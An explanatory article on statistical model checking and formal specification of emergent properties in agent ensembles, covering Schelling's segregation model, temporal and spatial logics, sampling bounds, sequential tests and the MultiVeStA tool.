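# Statistical model checking and formal verification of emergent properties in agent ensembles

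## What is an emergent property, and why is it hard to check?

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to meet a precisely stated requirement. A program simulates the system many times, checks each run against the requirement, and reports a probability with a margin of error. The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics and logic to establish whether a system meets its specification. Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied these techniques to agent ensembles, which are groups of interacting agents, often large and changing in membership, such as a robot swarm or the traders in an electronic market. The properties that matter in an ensemble usually belong to the whole group rather than to any single agent, such as whether a swarm stays together or a market crashes.

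A property of an ensemble of agents is emergent when it arises from their interaction and nobody wrote it into any agent's rules. An agent here is anything that has its own state and a rule for choosing its next action. The rules are often simple, and the difficulty comes from feedback. Hillston (2014), in *Challenges for Quantitative Analysis of Collective Adaptive Systems*, explains that the system's behaviour depends on the individuals, while the system's state influences what the individuals do next. Formal methods researchers call a large ensemble whose members adapt in this way a collective adaptive system, and Wirsing, De Nicola and Jähnichen (2022), in *Rigorous Engineering of Collective Adaptive Systems*, use "ensemble" as a synonym.

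### Schelling's checkerboard

The best-known example comes from economics. Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation individual choices could produce without organised exclusion or differences of income. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he scattered 138 counters of two kinds, stars and zeros, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, which left about a third of the squares empty. A counter stays where it is if at least half of the counters on the eight squares around it are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. Schelling moved the counters one at a time, by hand, until all of them met the condition.

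At the start, 43 of the 138 counters were discontented. On average, 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46 per cent of a star's were stars, about what random mixing gives. When the moving stopped, these shares had risen to five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. The rule does not require this separation, since alternating diagonal lines of stars and zeros would have left every counter content with an even mix.

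The cause is a cascade in which one move can prompt others. When a counter moves, its old neighbours of the same kind lose a like neighbour, and its new neighbours of the other kind gain an unlike one. Some of those counters were only just content and now have to move as well. The move also makes its new neighbours of the same kind less likely to leave. The effect depends steeply on the share of like neighbours a counter needs to be content. When counters needed about a third, the final ratio of like to unlike neighbours stayed below 1.5 to one, and when they needed half, it rose above four to one.

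An observer cannot infer the agents' rule from the final pattern alone either. In another of Schelling's trials, the counters had no objection to the other kind, but each needed three neighbours like itself in the eight squares around it. The board still ended with just over 75 per cent like neighbours, so the final pattern did not distinguish this rule from one requiring half of a counter's neighbours to be like it.

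Schelling also ran the first experiment twice from the same opening position, once working from the centre outwards (the result above) and once from the upper left corner. About 40 per cent of the counters finished with no unlike neighbour the first time, and two-thirds did the second time. Schelling thought that the order of moves changes the particular outcome a great deal but its general character very little, and that the samples were too small for serious generalisation. For decades the model was largely too hard to analyse rigorously. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) analysed it more generally in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* and proved that in some situations greater intolerance almost certainly leads to less segregation.

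### A word without an agreed definition

Researchers agree much more on examples of emergence than on what the word means. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) finds no consensus on a clear definition. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) repeats a complaint by Bankes, who writes on agent-based modelling, that nobody has a general algorithm for testing whether emergence happened in a simulation.

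Researchers define emergence in different ways. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) counts a property as emergent if it does not follow from the agents' individual policies alone, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed weak emergence, which *Artificiality in Social Sciences* summarises as covering the properties that can be derived only by simulation. Under that definition, whether a property is emergent seems to depend on what mathematicians can prove. Barmpalias and colleagues derived facts about segregation by proof, so on a strict reading those cases would not count as emergent. Some verification researchers instead define emergence in terms of a minimum number of agents.

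Formal methods can check whether a chosen property of the whole ensemble holds without settling whether that property is emergent. For example, "On average, at least four-fifths of a counter's neighbours are of its own kind" is a precise statement about a board, and a program can evaluate it.

### States, runs and model checking

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. For Schelling's board, it is the contents of all 208 squares. A run, or trace, is one complete execution recorded as a sequence of states. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons also include the time the system spends in each state before an event moves it on. They label every state with the basic facts that are true in it. On Schelling's board, one such fact could be "no counter is discontented".

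Models differ in how they move from one state to the next. In a Markov chain, the present state alone fixes the probability of each possible next state. Modern versions of Schelling's model are Markov chains. In the version used in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026), an unhappy agent moves to a randomly chosen empty cell, so the current board position determines the probability of each possible next position.

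Schelling's own procedure, however, had no exact rule for who moves next. A choice is nondeterministic if the model assigns no probabilities to its options. A Markov decision process combines nondeterminism with chance. In each state, the choice of action is nondeterministic, and the outcome of that action is random. A policy fixes all those choices in advance. Without a policy, segregation has no single probability, only a highest and a lowest probability over all possible policies.

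Model checking means deciding automatically whether every possible behaviour of a model satisfies a formally stated property. Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues describe its two inputs in *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*: a state-based description of the system, and a property written in a specification language such as a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. When the number of states is finite, model checking becomes a search of a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are possible steps. To check that two robots never occupy the same square, the program examines every state the system can reach for a collision. If it finds one, the path that led there is a counterexample that an engineer can replay.

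With probabilities in the model, the program calculates instead of merely searching. Suppose the question is how likely a Markov chain is to reach some target state eventually. Write x(s) for that probability when the system starts in state s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is a target, 0 if no path leads from s to a target, and otherwise

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of stepping from s to s′ and the sum runs over all states s′. This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Solving it is probabilistic model checking in its simplest form, and the answer is exact up to numerical rounding.

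### Why exhaustive checking breaks down

Emergent properties are hard to check with a calculation that has one unknown per state, because there can be far too many states. Schelling's small board, with equal numbers of stars and zeros, has more than 10^96 possible arrangements, too many for any computer to list.

Timing makes matters worse. Agents in an ensemble act concurrently, and a checker that has to cover every behaviour must allow for every order in which their actions could fall. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, illustrate this with traders who each carry out a fixed list of purchases and sales. Take three traders with four actions each. There are twelve actions in all, which would allow 12! orderings, but each trader's own four must stay in sequence, so one divides by 4! for each trader:

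12! / (4!)³ = 34,650.

Adding one trader and one action per trader raises the number of possible runs to 20! / (5!)⁴, about 11.7 billion. Going from twelve actions to twenty multiplies the number of runs by more than 300,000.

These figures count runs, but a model checker does not have to replay runs one at a time. If the traders did not affect one another, the state would depend only on how far each had got down the list. That gives 5³ = 125 states in the small case and 6⁴ = 1,296 in the larger, and a program that records the states it has visited would skip nearly all the repetition. But a purchase changes the price that the next seller sees, so the same actions in a different order can end in a different state, and much of the saving disappears. The agents whose behaviour depends most on one another are also the ones most likely to produce emergent properties.

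Inverso and colleagues list further sources of growth. A single yes-or-no choice inside an agent can double the number of states. Traders join and leave markets, so there may be no largest market size to check. Some properties, such as market stability, may need to be observed without a time limit. Even for simplified models of ant colonies, exhaustive analysis can become infeasible after a few rounds in which each ant acts once.

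When a system is hard to check as a whole, engineers usually verify its parts and infer the properties of the whole from them. Bortolussi and colleagues list a way to do this as an open need for collective systems, where the behaviour of single agents is easy to describe but the properties people care about are global. Checking a smaller ensemble is also risky, because a few agents may not show the emergent property.

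### Four ways round the explosion

One way to avoid covering every run is statistical model checking, which samples runs at random, checks the property on each, and estimates the probability that it holds. The *Statistical Model Checking* manual page for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, recommends sampling for very large models because the simulator works directly from the model's description and never constructs the full set of states. The technique also suits existing simulators. The tool that Blando and colleagues use only has to reset the simulation, advance it by a step and read off a value. The result carries a stated chance of error, and Bortolussi and colleagues warn that the number of simulation runs can make the method very computationally demanding for large ensembles.

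Designers can instead give up some freedom in how they program the agents. Computer scientists have built languages for ensembles whose constructs match the way collectives interact, and some of these languages guarantee certain properties. In a talk recorded in Hillston, Pitt and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Adaptive Systems*, Jacob Beal described aggregate programming, in which every program built from a certain set of operators provably has properties such as self-stabilisation, the ability to settle back into correct behaviour after a disturbance. New programs built from these operators need no separate proof of those properties. This approach doesn't help with systems already written in another way, or with natural ones such as flocks of birds.

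A third group of methods removes the number of agents from the problem. A thousand identical robots, each in one of four modes, have 4^1000 joint states. Mean-field approximation instead tracks the fraction of robots in each mode, using equations that describe how the four fractions change. It becomes more accurate as the population grows. Parameterised verification aims for a stronger result, a proof that a property holds for ensembles of every size, or of every size above a bound. Both methods rely on the agents being alike. Inverso and colleagues note that in population protocols, a model of computation for which tools can verify specific properties at unbounded size, the agents are all of one kind and necessarily very simple, unlike traders in a market.

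The remaining option is to watch the real system with a runtime monitor, a program that reports whether a formal property has so far held or failed. It needs no list of possible states, and in the simplest arrangement it raises an alarm when the observed behaviour departs from a specification. It cannot check runs that have not happened, and it may detect a failure too late to prevent it. In a large ensemble, there may also be no single observer that sees the whole system. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest checking locally and combining the results region by region, which they regard as straightforward for true-or-false answers and much harder for quantities.

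People combine these approaches, for instance by checking a small ensemble exhaustively over a short period and then simulating a large one for longer.

### From hardware to swarms

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. It built on Amir Pnueli's use of temporal logic to specify programs. Its greatest success was in checking hardware designs, which have many states but a fixed number of parts.

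Statistical model checking took shape in 2002, when Younes and Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University sought a way to verify systems whose timing was too complex for the numerical methods of the day. Their procedure requires only the ability to generate sample runs. It treats "the property holds with at least this probability" as a hypothesis and tests it on simulated runs. The user sets in advance the largest acceptable chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true and of accepting it when it is false. The procedure was not designed for agent ensembles, but it suits them because it does not depend on the model's internal structure.

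Work on swarms began separately. In 2003 and 2004, researchers on a NASA project for swarms of small spacecraft compared four formal specification techniques and concluded that none was sufficient on its own. In 2005 Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, tried temporal logic on robots that keep together by turning back whenever they lose radio contact with their neighbours. They specified each robot, combined these specifications into one for the swarm, wrote the desired collective behaviour in the same logic, and asked whether the swarm's specification implied that behaviour. The formulas allowed for every order in which the robots might act. An automatic theorem prover could handle the problem once they had rewritten it for a finite number of robots on a finite grid, though it was relatively slow. The simplifications were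 severe, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that the specification fell well short of even their simplest algorithm.

European funding brought the strands together in the following decade. The ASCENS project developed languages and engineering methods for ensembles of software components and robots. QUANTICOL focused on quantitative questions, and developed a language for describing collective systems, a logic for stating requirements, and tools for checking whether the described systems meet them. Hillston's examples of these questions include how many buses a city needs at peak time and how large its bicycle stations should be. When members of this community met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in December 2014, mean-field techniques for verification were still at an early stage, according to Bortolussi and colleagues.

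The same year, the subject gained a regular venue when ISoLA, an international symposium on applications of formal methods, held a track on the rigorous engineering of collective adaptive systems. The track returned in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, and ISoLA's *Tracks* (2026) lists it again with "in the Age of Pervasive AI" added to the title. In a paper on financial markets written for the 2026 symposium, Inverso and colleagues write that simulation is still the most common way to study collective behaviour, and that the formal tools seldom get past simple illustrative examples and proofs of concept.

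## How is a property of the whole ensemble written down precisely?

A program cannot check the property "the swarm reaches agreement" until someone specifies how many agents must agree, by when, for how long, and how often a swarm that depends on chance may fail. A specification language is a formal notation in which the writer must settle these points. Most specification languages for ensembles extend temporal logic with features such as probabilities, counts of agents or positions in space.

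### Time and probability

Temporal logic begins with basic statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "robots 3 and 7 are in radio contact". Its operators turn these into statements about the sequence of states in a run. At a given moment, "always φ" holds if φ is true from that moment on, "eventually φ" if φ is true at that moment or later, and "next φ" if φ is true at the following moment. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ is true at the given moment or later, and φ is true at every moment from the given one until then. "Eventually φ" can also be written as "true until φ", and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ".

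Operators can be nested, and their order matters. In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues wrote two properties for robots that turn back when they lose touch with their neighbours. The first has the form "always eventually": again and again, there is a moment when every robot has another within radio range. The second has the form "eventually always": from some moment on, every robot has at least k others in range. Winfield and colleagues point out that a swarm that has split into separate groups of k + 1 robots also satisfies the second property. The formula is exact, but it does not guarantee that the swarm stays together, as the engineers wanted.

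A finite simulation cannot always show whether a property φ eventually becomes true, because that might happen after the simulation stops. Arnold, Baleani and colleagues (2017) therefore put a time bound on every temporal operator in *An Application of SMC to continuous validation of heterogeneous systems*. F≤t φ means that φ becomes true within t time units, and G≤t φ means that φ stays true for the next t time units.

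When a model involves chance, some runs satisfy a formula and others do not. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds an operator P, which compares the probability of satisfying a formula with a bound. In an example from the PRISM project, any message sent over a network must arrive within 10 steps with probability at least 0.95.

These pieces are enough to translate the sentence "with probability at least 0.9, at least 80% of agents agree within 60 steps". Suppose there are N agents, each holding opinion A or opinion B, and let nA and nB be the numbers holding each. The translation works from the inside out:

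1. A fact about one state: *agree* is true when nA ≥ 0.8N or nB ≥ 0.8N.
2. A property of one run: F≤60 *agree*.
3. A property of the model, from a given starting state: P≥0.9 [ F≤60 *agree* ].

In PRISM's notation the whole property is one line:

`P>=0.9 [ F<=60 (nA >= 0.8*N | nB >= 0.8*N) ]`

The English sentence leaves open how long the agreement must last. The formula accepts a run in which 80% of the agents agree at step 37 but no longer do at step 38. Someone who wants the agreement to last another 20 steps needs F≤60 G≤20 *agree*. PCTL does not allow that formula, because its time operators apply only to facts about states, not directly to one another. The nearest PCTL version is P≥0.9 [ F≤60 P≥1 [ G≤20 *agree* ] ], which is stricter because the run must reach a state from which agreement is certain to last. The time-bounded logic that Arnold and colleagues use allows the direct nesting,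 and a tool that checks one run at a time can evaluate the nested formula without changes.

### Counting agents

The example relied on variables that already held the head counts. Ordinary temporal logic has no counting operator, so a formula built from facts about individual robots would have to list every group that could meet the threshold. For "at least 80 of these 100 robots", that means about 5 × 10^20 groups.

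Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, solve this by pairing a formula with a number. The proposition [φ, m] is true when at least m robots satisfy φ, whichever robots they are. "At most five" is then the negation of "at least six". The position of the time operator matters here too. "Eventually [A, 80]" requires at least 80 agents to hold opinion A at the same moment, while "[Eventually A, 80]" requires only that at least 80 agents each hold it at some time. The second formula is wrong for a claim about consensus, because it can be true of a swarm in which no more than five agents ever held A together.

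"At the same moment" is hard to define when robots have no common clock. Sahin and colleagues give each robot a counter of the steps it has completed and limit the difference between any two counters. They then plan routes that satisfy the specification whenever the counters stay within that limit.

Goals stated as absolute numbers work badly when agents join and leave, so Bortolussi and colleagues suggest stating them as proportions. Arnold and colleagues built a requirements language on this principle. One of their examples, from a model of a city's emergency services, is that the total area on fire must always stay below 1 per cent of the total area of the districts. The requirement applies unchanged if the city gains a district. But the share of agents that agree can rise because dissenters leave, so a designer who cares about persuasion has to constrain departures as well.

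Percentages can also refer to time. Arnold and colleagues use an operator that adds up how long a condition has been true, so a requirement can state that a system must have been working for at least 90 per cent of the elapsed time. In a requirement, "90 per cent" may therefore refer to the agents, the time or the runs.

Counting also turns a property of one agent into a property of the collective. Massink, Bortolussi and colleagues (2014), in *Foundations of scalable verification for stochastic logics*, take a formula about an individual, count how many agents satisfy it at time t, and ask how likely that count is to reach a threshold θ. In a bicycle-sharing scheme, the individual formula might be that a user finds a bicycle within a kilometre, and the collective property that a large fraction of users do.

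### Space

None of these formulas accounts for where the agents are. In a spatial logic, a formula is true or false at a place, as a temporal formula is at a moment. Massink and colleagues reviewed the older spatial logics and found them too local for collective systems, because they describe a point by what lies immediately around it. If a red ring encloses one blue patch and not another, a point deep inside the first patch satisfies the same formulas as a point deep inside the second, because the red touches neither point.

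Later logics therefore include a "surrounded" operator, a spatial counterpart of "until". In the spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which has operators for following paths through a network of agents, the operator combines three conditions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the definition. Applied to the squares of Schelling's board, a star is surrounded by zeros within distance d if:

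- the square holds a star;
- no path through stars leads, within distance d, to a square that holds neither a star nor a zero;
- no path through stars leads to a star at distance d or more.

Some consequences of the definition might surprise a reader of the English phrase. A cluster of stars that touches one empty square is not surrounded by zeros, unless the writer replaces "zero" with "zero or empty". A cluster in the corner of the board can be surrounded with zeros on only two sides, because there are no squares beyond the edge.

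Path operators also fix the swarm property that allowed the robots to split up. The new formula requires that a chain of radio contacts always connects every robot to one chosen landmark robot. If the swarm splits in two, the robots in the part without the landmark have no such chain, and the formula is false.

Agents often have more than one network between them, since a drone may see another that it cannot talk to. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's incoming or outgoing links across several networks at once, and can restrict the count to neighbours that satisfy a further formula. One of its examples is the redundancy requirement that, at all times, at least one other agent can either sense agent i or communicate with it.

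### How nearly a property holds

A yes-or-no verdict can be the same for a swarm that peaks at 79 per cent agreement and one that never passes 50. In signal temporal logic, which Zhao and colleagues extend, each basic statement has the form "this measured quantity is at least zero", so the quantity's value can serve as a score. In the usual scheme, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

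Let s(t) be the share of agents holding the more popular opinion at step t. The basic condition is s(t) − 0.8 ≥ 0, and the score of "eventually within 60 steps" is the largest value of s(t) − 0.8 up to step 60. A run that peaks at 83 per cent in that time scores +0.03, one that peaks at 79 per cent scores −0.01, and one that peaks at 55 per cent scores −0.25. A positive score means that the run satisfies the property, and the size of the score is the margin by which the run clears or misses the 80 per cent threshold. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (2026) extends quantitative scoring to the link-counting operators of Zhao and colleagues.

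Over many runs the scores form a distribution, and Massink and colleagues found that it can reveal when a system has two typical outcomes, which a single probability would hide. They also tuned a model's parameters by maximising the average score, because in the few examples they examined, settings with a higher average also tended to satisfy the property more often. That relationship need not hold elsewhere. For example, if nine runs miss by 0.01 and one succeeds by 0.2, their average score is higher than that of ten runs that all succeed by 0.005.

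### What the agents know

Eighty per cent of a swarm may agree without any robot being able to tell, which matters if the robots are supposed to stop deliberating and act once they have a majority. Researchers on multi-agent systems often extend temporal logic with further operators, and logics of knowledge add a knowledge operator for each agent. "Agent i knows φ" is true in a state if φ is true in every reachable state that looks the same to agent i. A robot that sees only four neighbours, all holding opinion A, does not know that 80% of the swarm agrees if it would see the same thing in some reachable state where the rest of the swarm is evenly split.

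"Within 60 steps, 80% agree and every agent knows it" is therefore much stronger than the formula translated earlier, and harder to check by sampling. Whether a robot knows something depends on states that other runs could reach, so no single run can establish it. Simulation can refute a claim that a robot knows φ by finding two reachable states that look the same to the robot but differ on φ. Confirming the claim requires covering every reachable state, as some exhaustive checkers for swarms do.

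### Expected values instead of verdicts

For many collective properties, nobody has a natural threshold. An economist studying unemployment in a simulated economy usually wants its typical path over time, and a verdict on whether it ever exceeded 8 per cent would throw most of that away. MultiQuaTEx, the query language of the statistical model checker MultiVeStA, is designed for such questions. This query requests the expected share of agreeing agents at each of the first 60 steps:

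```
shareAt(t, name) =
  if (s.rval("steps") == t) then s.rval(name)
  else # shareAt(t, name) fi;

eval parametric(E[ shareAt(k, "agreeing") ], k, 1, 1, 60);
```

The first three lines define an operator that MultiVeStA evaluates on one run. `s.rval` reads a number from the simulator's current state. If the simulation has reached step t, the operator returns the requested number. Otherwise, `#` advances the simulation one step and the operator starts again. In the last line, E stands for expected value, and the three numbers make k run from 1 to 60 in steps of 1. MultiVeStA averages over independent runs to produce 60 estimates, each with its own confidence interval. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern to follow unemployment and growth in a simulated economy at every tenth step from 101 to 591.

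Probabilities are a special case of expected values. If an operator returns 1 when a run reaches 80% agreement by step 60 and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability in the PCTL formula. PRISM also supports expected-value queries for quantities that accumulate along a run until some condition holds.

The expected share of agents holding the more popular opinion is easy to confuse with the probability that this share reaches a given level. Suppose that eight runs in ten end in complete agreement and the other two in an even split. The expected final share is 90%, but the probability of ending with at least 80% agreement is 0.8. If every run ended at exactly 80% agreement, the expected share would fall to 80% and the probability would rise to 1.

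### Four kinds of market property

Which language to use depends on the property, and markets have properties of very different kinds. Inverso and colleagues sort them into four groups.

Core properties follow from the design of the trading mechanism. For instance, after the exchange has processed the orders, the highest price any buyer offers must be below the lowest price any seller will accept. An "always" formula expresses this requirement, and a single run that violates it shows that the property does not hold.

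Strategic properties depend on how traders exploit the rules. In sniping, for example, a fast trader accepts an out-of-date offer before its owner can withdraw it. Whether this happens depends on the traders' policies, so a specification has to fix those policies or cover every policy a trader might adopt. Inverso and colleagues contrast exchanges that process each order as it arrives with auctions that collect orders over a short interval and process them together, which reduces the advantage of speed.

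Market-quality properties, such as the gap between buying and selling prices, the volume available to trade, and stability, describe the market as a whole and result from both the mechanism and the traders' behaviour. The question is usually whether a new design improves them, so the natural specification compares their expected values under two designs.

Observed regularities are patterns that economists have found in historical data from many markets. One is the square-root law of price impact, by which an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far on average. Another is heavy tails, meaning that very large price movements happen far more often than they would under a normal distribution. If daily movements were normally distributed, one of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 1.7 million days, or roughly 7,000 years of trading.

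Heavy tails are a property of the distribution over runs, because they concern how often price movements of each size occur. No temporal formula about one run can express them. A run with a crash does not show that a market model has heavy tails, since a model without them will occasionally produce a crash too, and a calm run does not show that they are absent. In MultiQuaTEx one could estimate the expected proportion of days with movements beyond two, three, four and five standard deviations, and compare these proportions with those of a normal distribution.

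Economists have only one run of history from which to measure heavy tails in real markets, so they treat its many days as many observations. This is sound only if a long enough run passes through everything the market can do, in the right proportions. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of that assumption for simulated economies. The test estimates the same long-run average from one very long run and from many separate runs. If the two estimates differ by more than the requested precision, the model may, for example, settle into one of several regimes, and a single run would reveal only one of them. Economists cannot apply the test to a real market because they cannot rerun the market.

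### Properties nobody thought of

In all these languages, an analyst can check only the properties that somebody has written down, which is a particular problem for emergent behaviour. The method that Winfield and colleagues propose includes a step for specifying "any anticipated or desired emergent behaviours", which leaves out the unanticipated ones. A swarm could satisfy every formula its designers wrote and still do something harmful that none of them had imagined.

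The objection is strong, but it applies more to unforeseen outcomes than to unforeseen causes. A formula requiring a swarm to stay connected is false whenever the swarm splits, even for a reason no engineer foresaw. Designers can therefore guard against many surprises by specifying the few outcomes they could not accept.

One way to cover outcomes nobody has listed is to derive properties from the runs themselves. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), a survey, describes work that infers formulas for swarms in graph temporal logic, which covers properties of agents on a network over time. The inference program typically receives runs that people have labelled, for example as good or bad, and searches for a formula that separates them. An engineer can then read the formula and decide whether it describes something worth checking.

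Process mining reconstructs a diagram of a system's behaviour from records of its execution, and it needs no labels. *White-box validation of quantitative product lines by statistical model checking* (2024) applies it to the simulations that MultiVeStA has already run for a numerical query. In a model of a configurable vending machine, the query used 1,440 simulations with a price limit of 10 and 1,600 with a limit of 15. Without writing a query about cappuccino, the analysts could see from the diagrams that the machine could add or remove its cappuccino option only under the higher limit. A vending machine is far simpler than an ensemble, though. Blando and colleagues, who checked Schelling's model with one agent driven by a language model, list process mining as future work, along with anomaly detection on the simulated time series.

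Anomaly detection flags runs that differ from the rest, so it could pick out the rare run in which a market collapses. It would probably have missed Schelling's discovery, because segregation was the ordinary result in his trials and a detector trained on those runs would not flag it. To detect the segregation, somebody would have to compare his model with a different one, such as one in which the counters move at random.

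Mining can find only patterns that its formula language can express in terms of the recorded quantities. A program that searches thousands of candidate formulas will also find some that fit its runs by chance, so an analyst has to test a mined formula on fresh runs before relying on it.

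## How does statistical model checking reach a verdict from simulations?

A statistical model checker treats a simulated system much like a biased coin. Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it, as a toss comes up heads or tails, and the probability that the formula holds is the coin's unknown bias. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview*, describe the basic procedure, which has four steps:

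1. Reset the simulator to its starting state with a fresh random seed.
2. Simulate one run and check the formula on it.
3. Record 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.
4. Repeat until the recorded numbers justify an answer.

The swarm property from the previous section requires at least 80% of the agents to agree within 60 steps. Because the property has a time limit, every run yields a 0 or a 1. If a run reaches agreement at step 37, the property holds and a checker can end the run there. *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (Ghiorzi and Tacchella, 2026) describes a tool for robot software that ends each run as soon as all its properties are certain to hold or one of them has failed.

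The answer can be an estimate of the probability that a property holds, with a margin of error, or a yes or no to whether that probability reaches a required level.

### Estimating the probability

If s of k runs satisfy the formula, the natural estimate of the true probability p is s/k. The user chooses a margin ε and an error probability δ, and wants the estimate to lie within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. Computer scientists call such a result probably approximately correct. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the margin is one percentage point and the confidence level is 95%.

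Many tools choose k with a bound that the statistician Okamoto proved in 1959. The chance that the estimate exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²), and the chance that it falls short by as much has the same limit. Allowing each kind of miss a probability of δ/2 and solving for k gives

k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. Halving the margin quadruples that number, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of runs.

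The Okamoto bound is safe but requires more simulations than necessary, because the estimate misses much less often than the bound allows. The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible number of successes. It excludes values of p so low that s or more successes would have probability below δ/2, and values so high that s or fewer would.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares the Okamoto bound with the Clopper-Pearson interval using a possibly loaded die that is thrown five times without showing one particular face. At 90% confidence, the Okamoto bound puts the probability of that face between 0 and 0.55, while Clopper-Pearson puts it between 0 and 0.45.

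*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Okamoto needs 18,445 runs whatever the true probability. Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701, and it needs that many when half of the runs succeed, because the outcomes vary most there. If 95% succeed, 9,701 runs give a margin of less than 0.005. Budde and colleagues conclude that tools should stop using the Okamoto bound for probabilities.

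### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes the user only needs to know whether p reaches a required level, such as 0.9 for the swarm. Reliably distinguishing a true probability of 0.8999 from one of 0.9001 takes an enormous number of runs, so the user sets an indifference region around the threshold, from p1 to p0, within which either answer is acceptable. With p1 = 0.85 and p0 = 0.95, the test chooses between "p is at least 0.95" and "p is at most 0.85".

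As in Younes and Simmons's procedure, the user also sets two error rates, α for rejecting the swarm when p is at least 0.95 and β for accepting it when p is at most 0.85. In this example, both are 0.05.

The simplest test fixes the number of runs in advance. The smallest such plan here has 93 runs and accepts the swarm if at least 85 succeed. It wastes runs when the evidence is lopsided, because if the first 85 all succeeded, the last eight could not change the verdict.

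The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, weighs the evidence after every run. After s successes and f failures, it computes

p1m/p0m = p1^s · (1 − p1)^f / (p0^s · (1 − p0)^f),

where m = s + f is the number of runs so far. The top line is the probability of these results if p were 0.85, and the bottom line is their probability if p were 0.95. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, and each failure multiplies it by 0.15/0.05, which is 3.

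A large ratio is evidence for the lower probability. The test rejects the swarm once the ratio reaches A = (1 − β)/α, which is 19 here, and accepts it once the ratio falls to B = β/(1 − α), which is 1/19, or about 0.053. Legay and Delahaye print these two rules the wrong way round, so a program that copied them would accept a swarm that had failed three times in a row.

Three straight failures bring the ratio to 27, so the test rejects. After 26 straight successes the ratio is 0.055, which is still too high to accept. The 27th brings it to 0.050, so the test accepts. One failure cancels about ten successes, so a swarm that fails once needs 37 successes to be accepted instead of 27.

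Wald's approximate formula gives an average of about 50 runs if p is 0.95 and about 40 if p is 0.85. The test is slowest inside the indifference region, where it averages about 70 runs when p is near 0.91. Estimating p to within a percentage point would take thousands of runs, but the test's verdict is less informative, since an accepted swarm might reach agreement in 93% of runs or in all of them.

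Wald's values for A and B are approximations, which guarantee that the two actual error rates add up to no more than α + β, but one of them may slightly exceed its own limit. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Younes's doctoral thesis, the target rates were 0.2 and 0.1, and the guaranteed upper bounds were 0.222 and 0.125. Over 10,000 simulated repetitions, the observed rates were 0.175 and 0.082, both below the targets.

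### Why the number of states does not matter

None of these formulas contains the number of states or agents, because each run contributes a single 0 or 1, and the distribution of the sum of k independent zeros and ones depends only on k and p. Schelling's board has more than 10^96 arrangements, but it produces the same statistics as a two-state model if the properties being checked hold with the same probability. The same argument applies to systems with infinitely many states.

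Sampling leaves almost every state of a large system unvisited, but the guarantee still holds because those states affect the answer only in proportion to how often runs reach them. If one run in 10,000 reaches a particular set of states, ignoring those states changes p by at most 0.0001. That error is acceptable when estimating an ordinary probability, but not when looking for a rare catastrophe.

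Each run does take longer for a larger ensemble. If one run takes a minute, 18,445 runs take a single processor nearly 13 days. The runs can be split across processors because none depends on another's result. Vandin and colleagues cut the analysis of one simulated economy from 15 days to about 16 hours on a machine with 20 cores.

Statistical model checking assumes that runs are independent and that the model assigns a probability to every choice. Legay and Delahaye warn that it therefore does not apply directly to models with nondeterministic choices.

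### Connecting a simulator to MultiVeStA

Most agent simulations are ordinary programs written without verification in mind. MultiVeStA can still analyse them through the three operations mentioned earlier, named `reset(seed)`, `next` and `eval(obs)`. The seed gives each run its own random numbers, and `obs` is the name of the quantity to read, such as the share of agents that agree.

The connection can take very little code. Blando and colleagues added a short loop to the existing C++ code of the Keynes+Schumpeter model, the simulated economy from the previous section, without having to rewrite the model. The loop reads text commands. The command "next" runs a step, "reset" starts a new run, and the loop treats any other text as the name of a quantity and prints its value.

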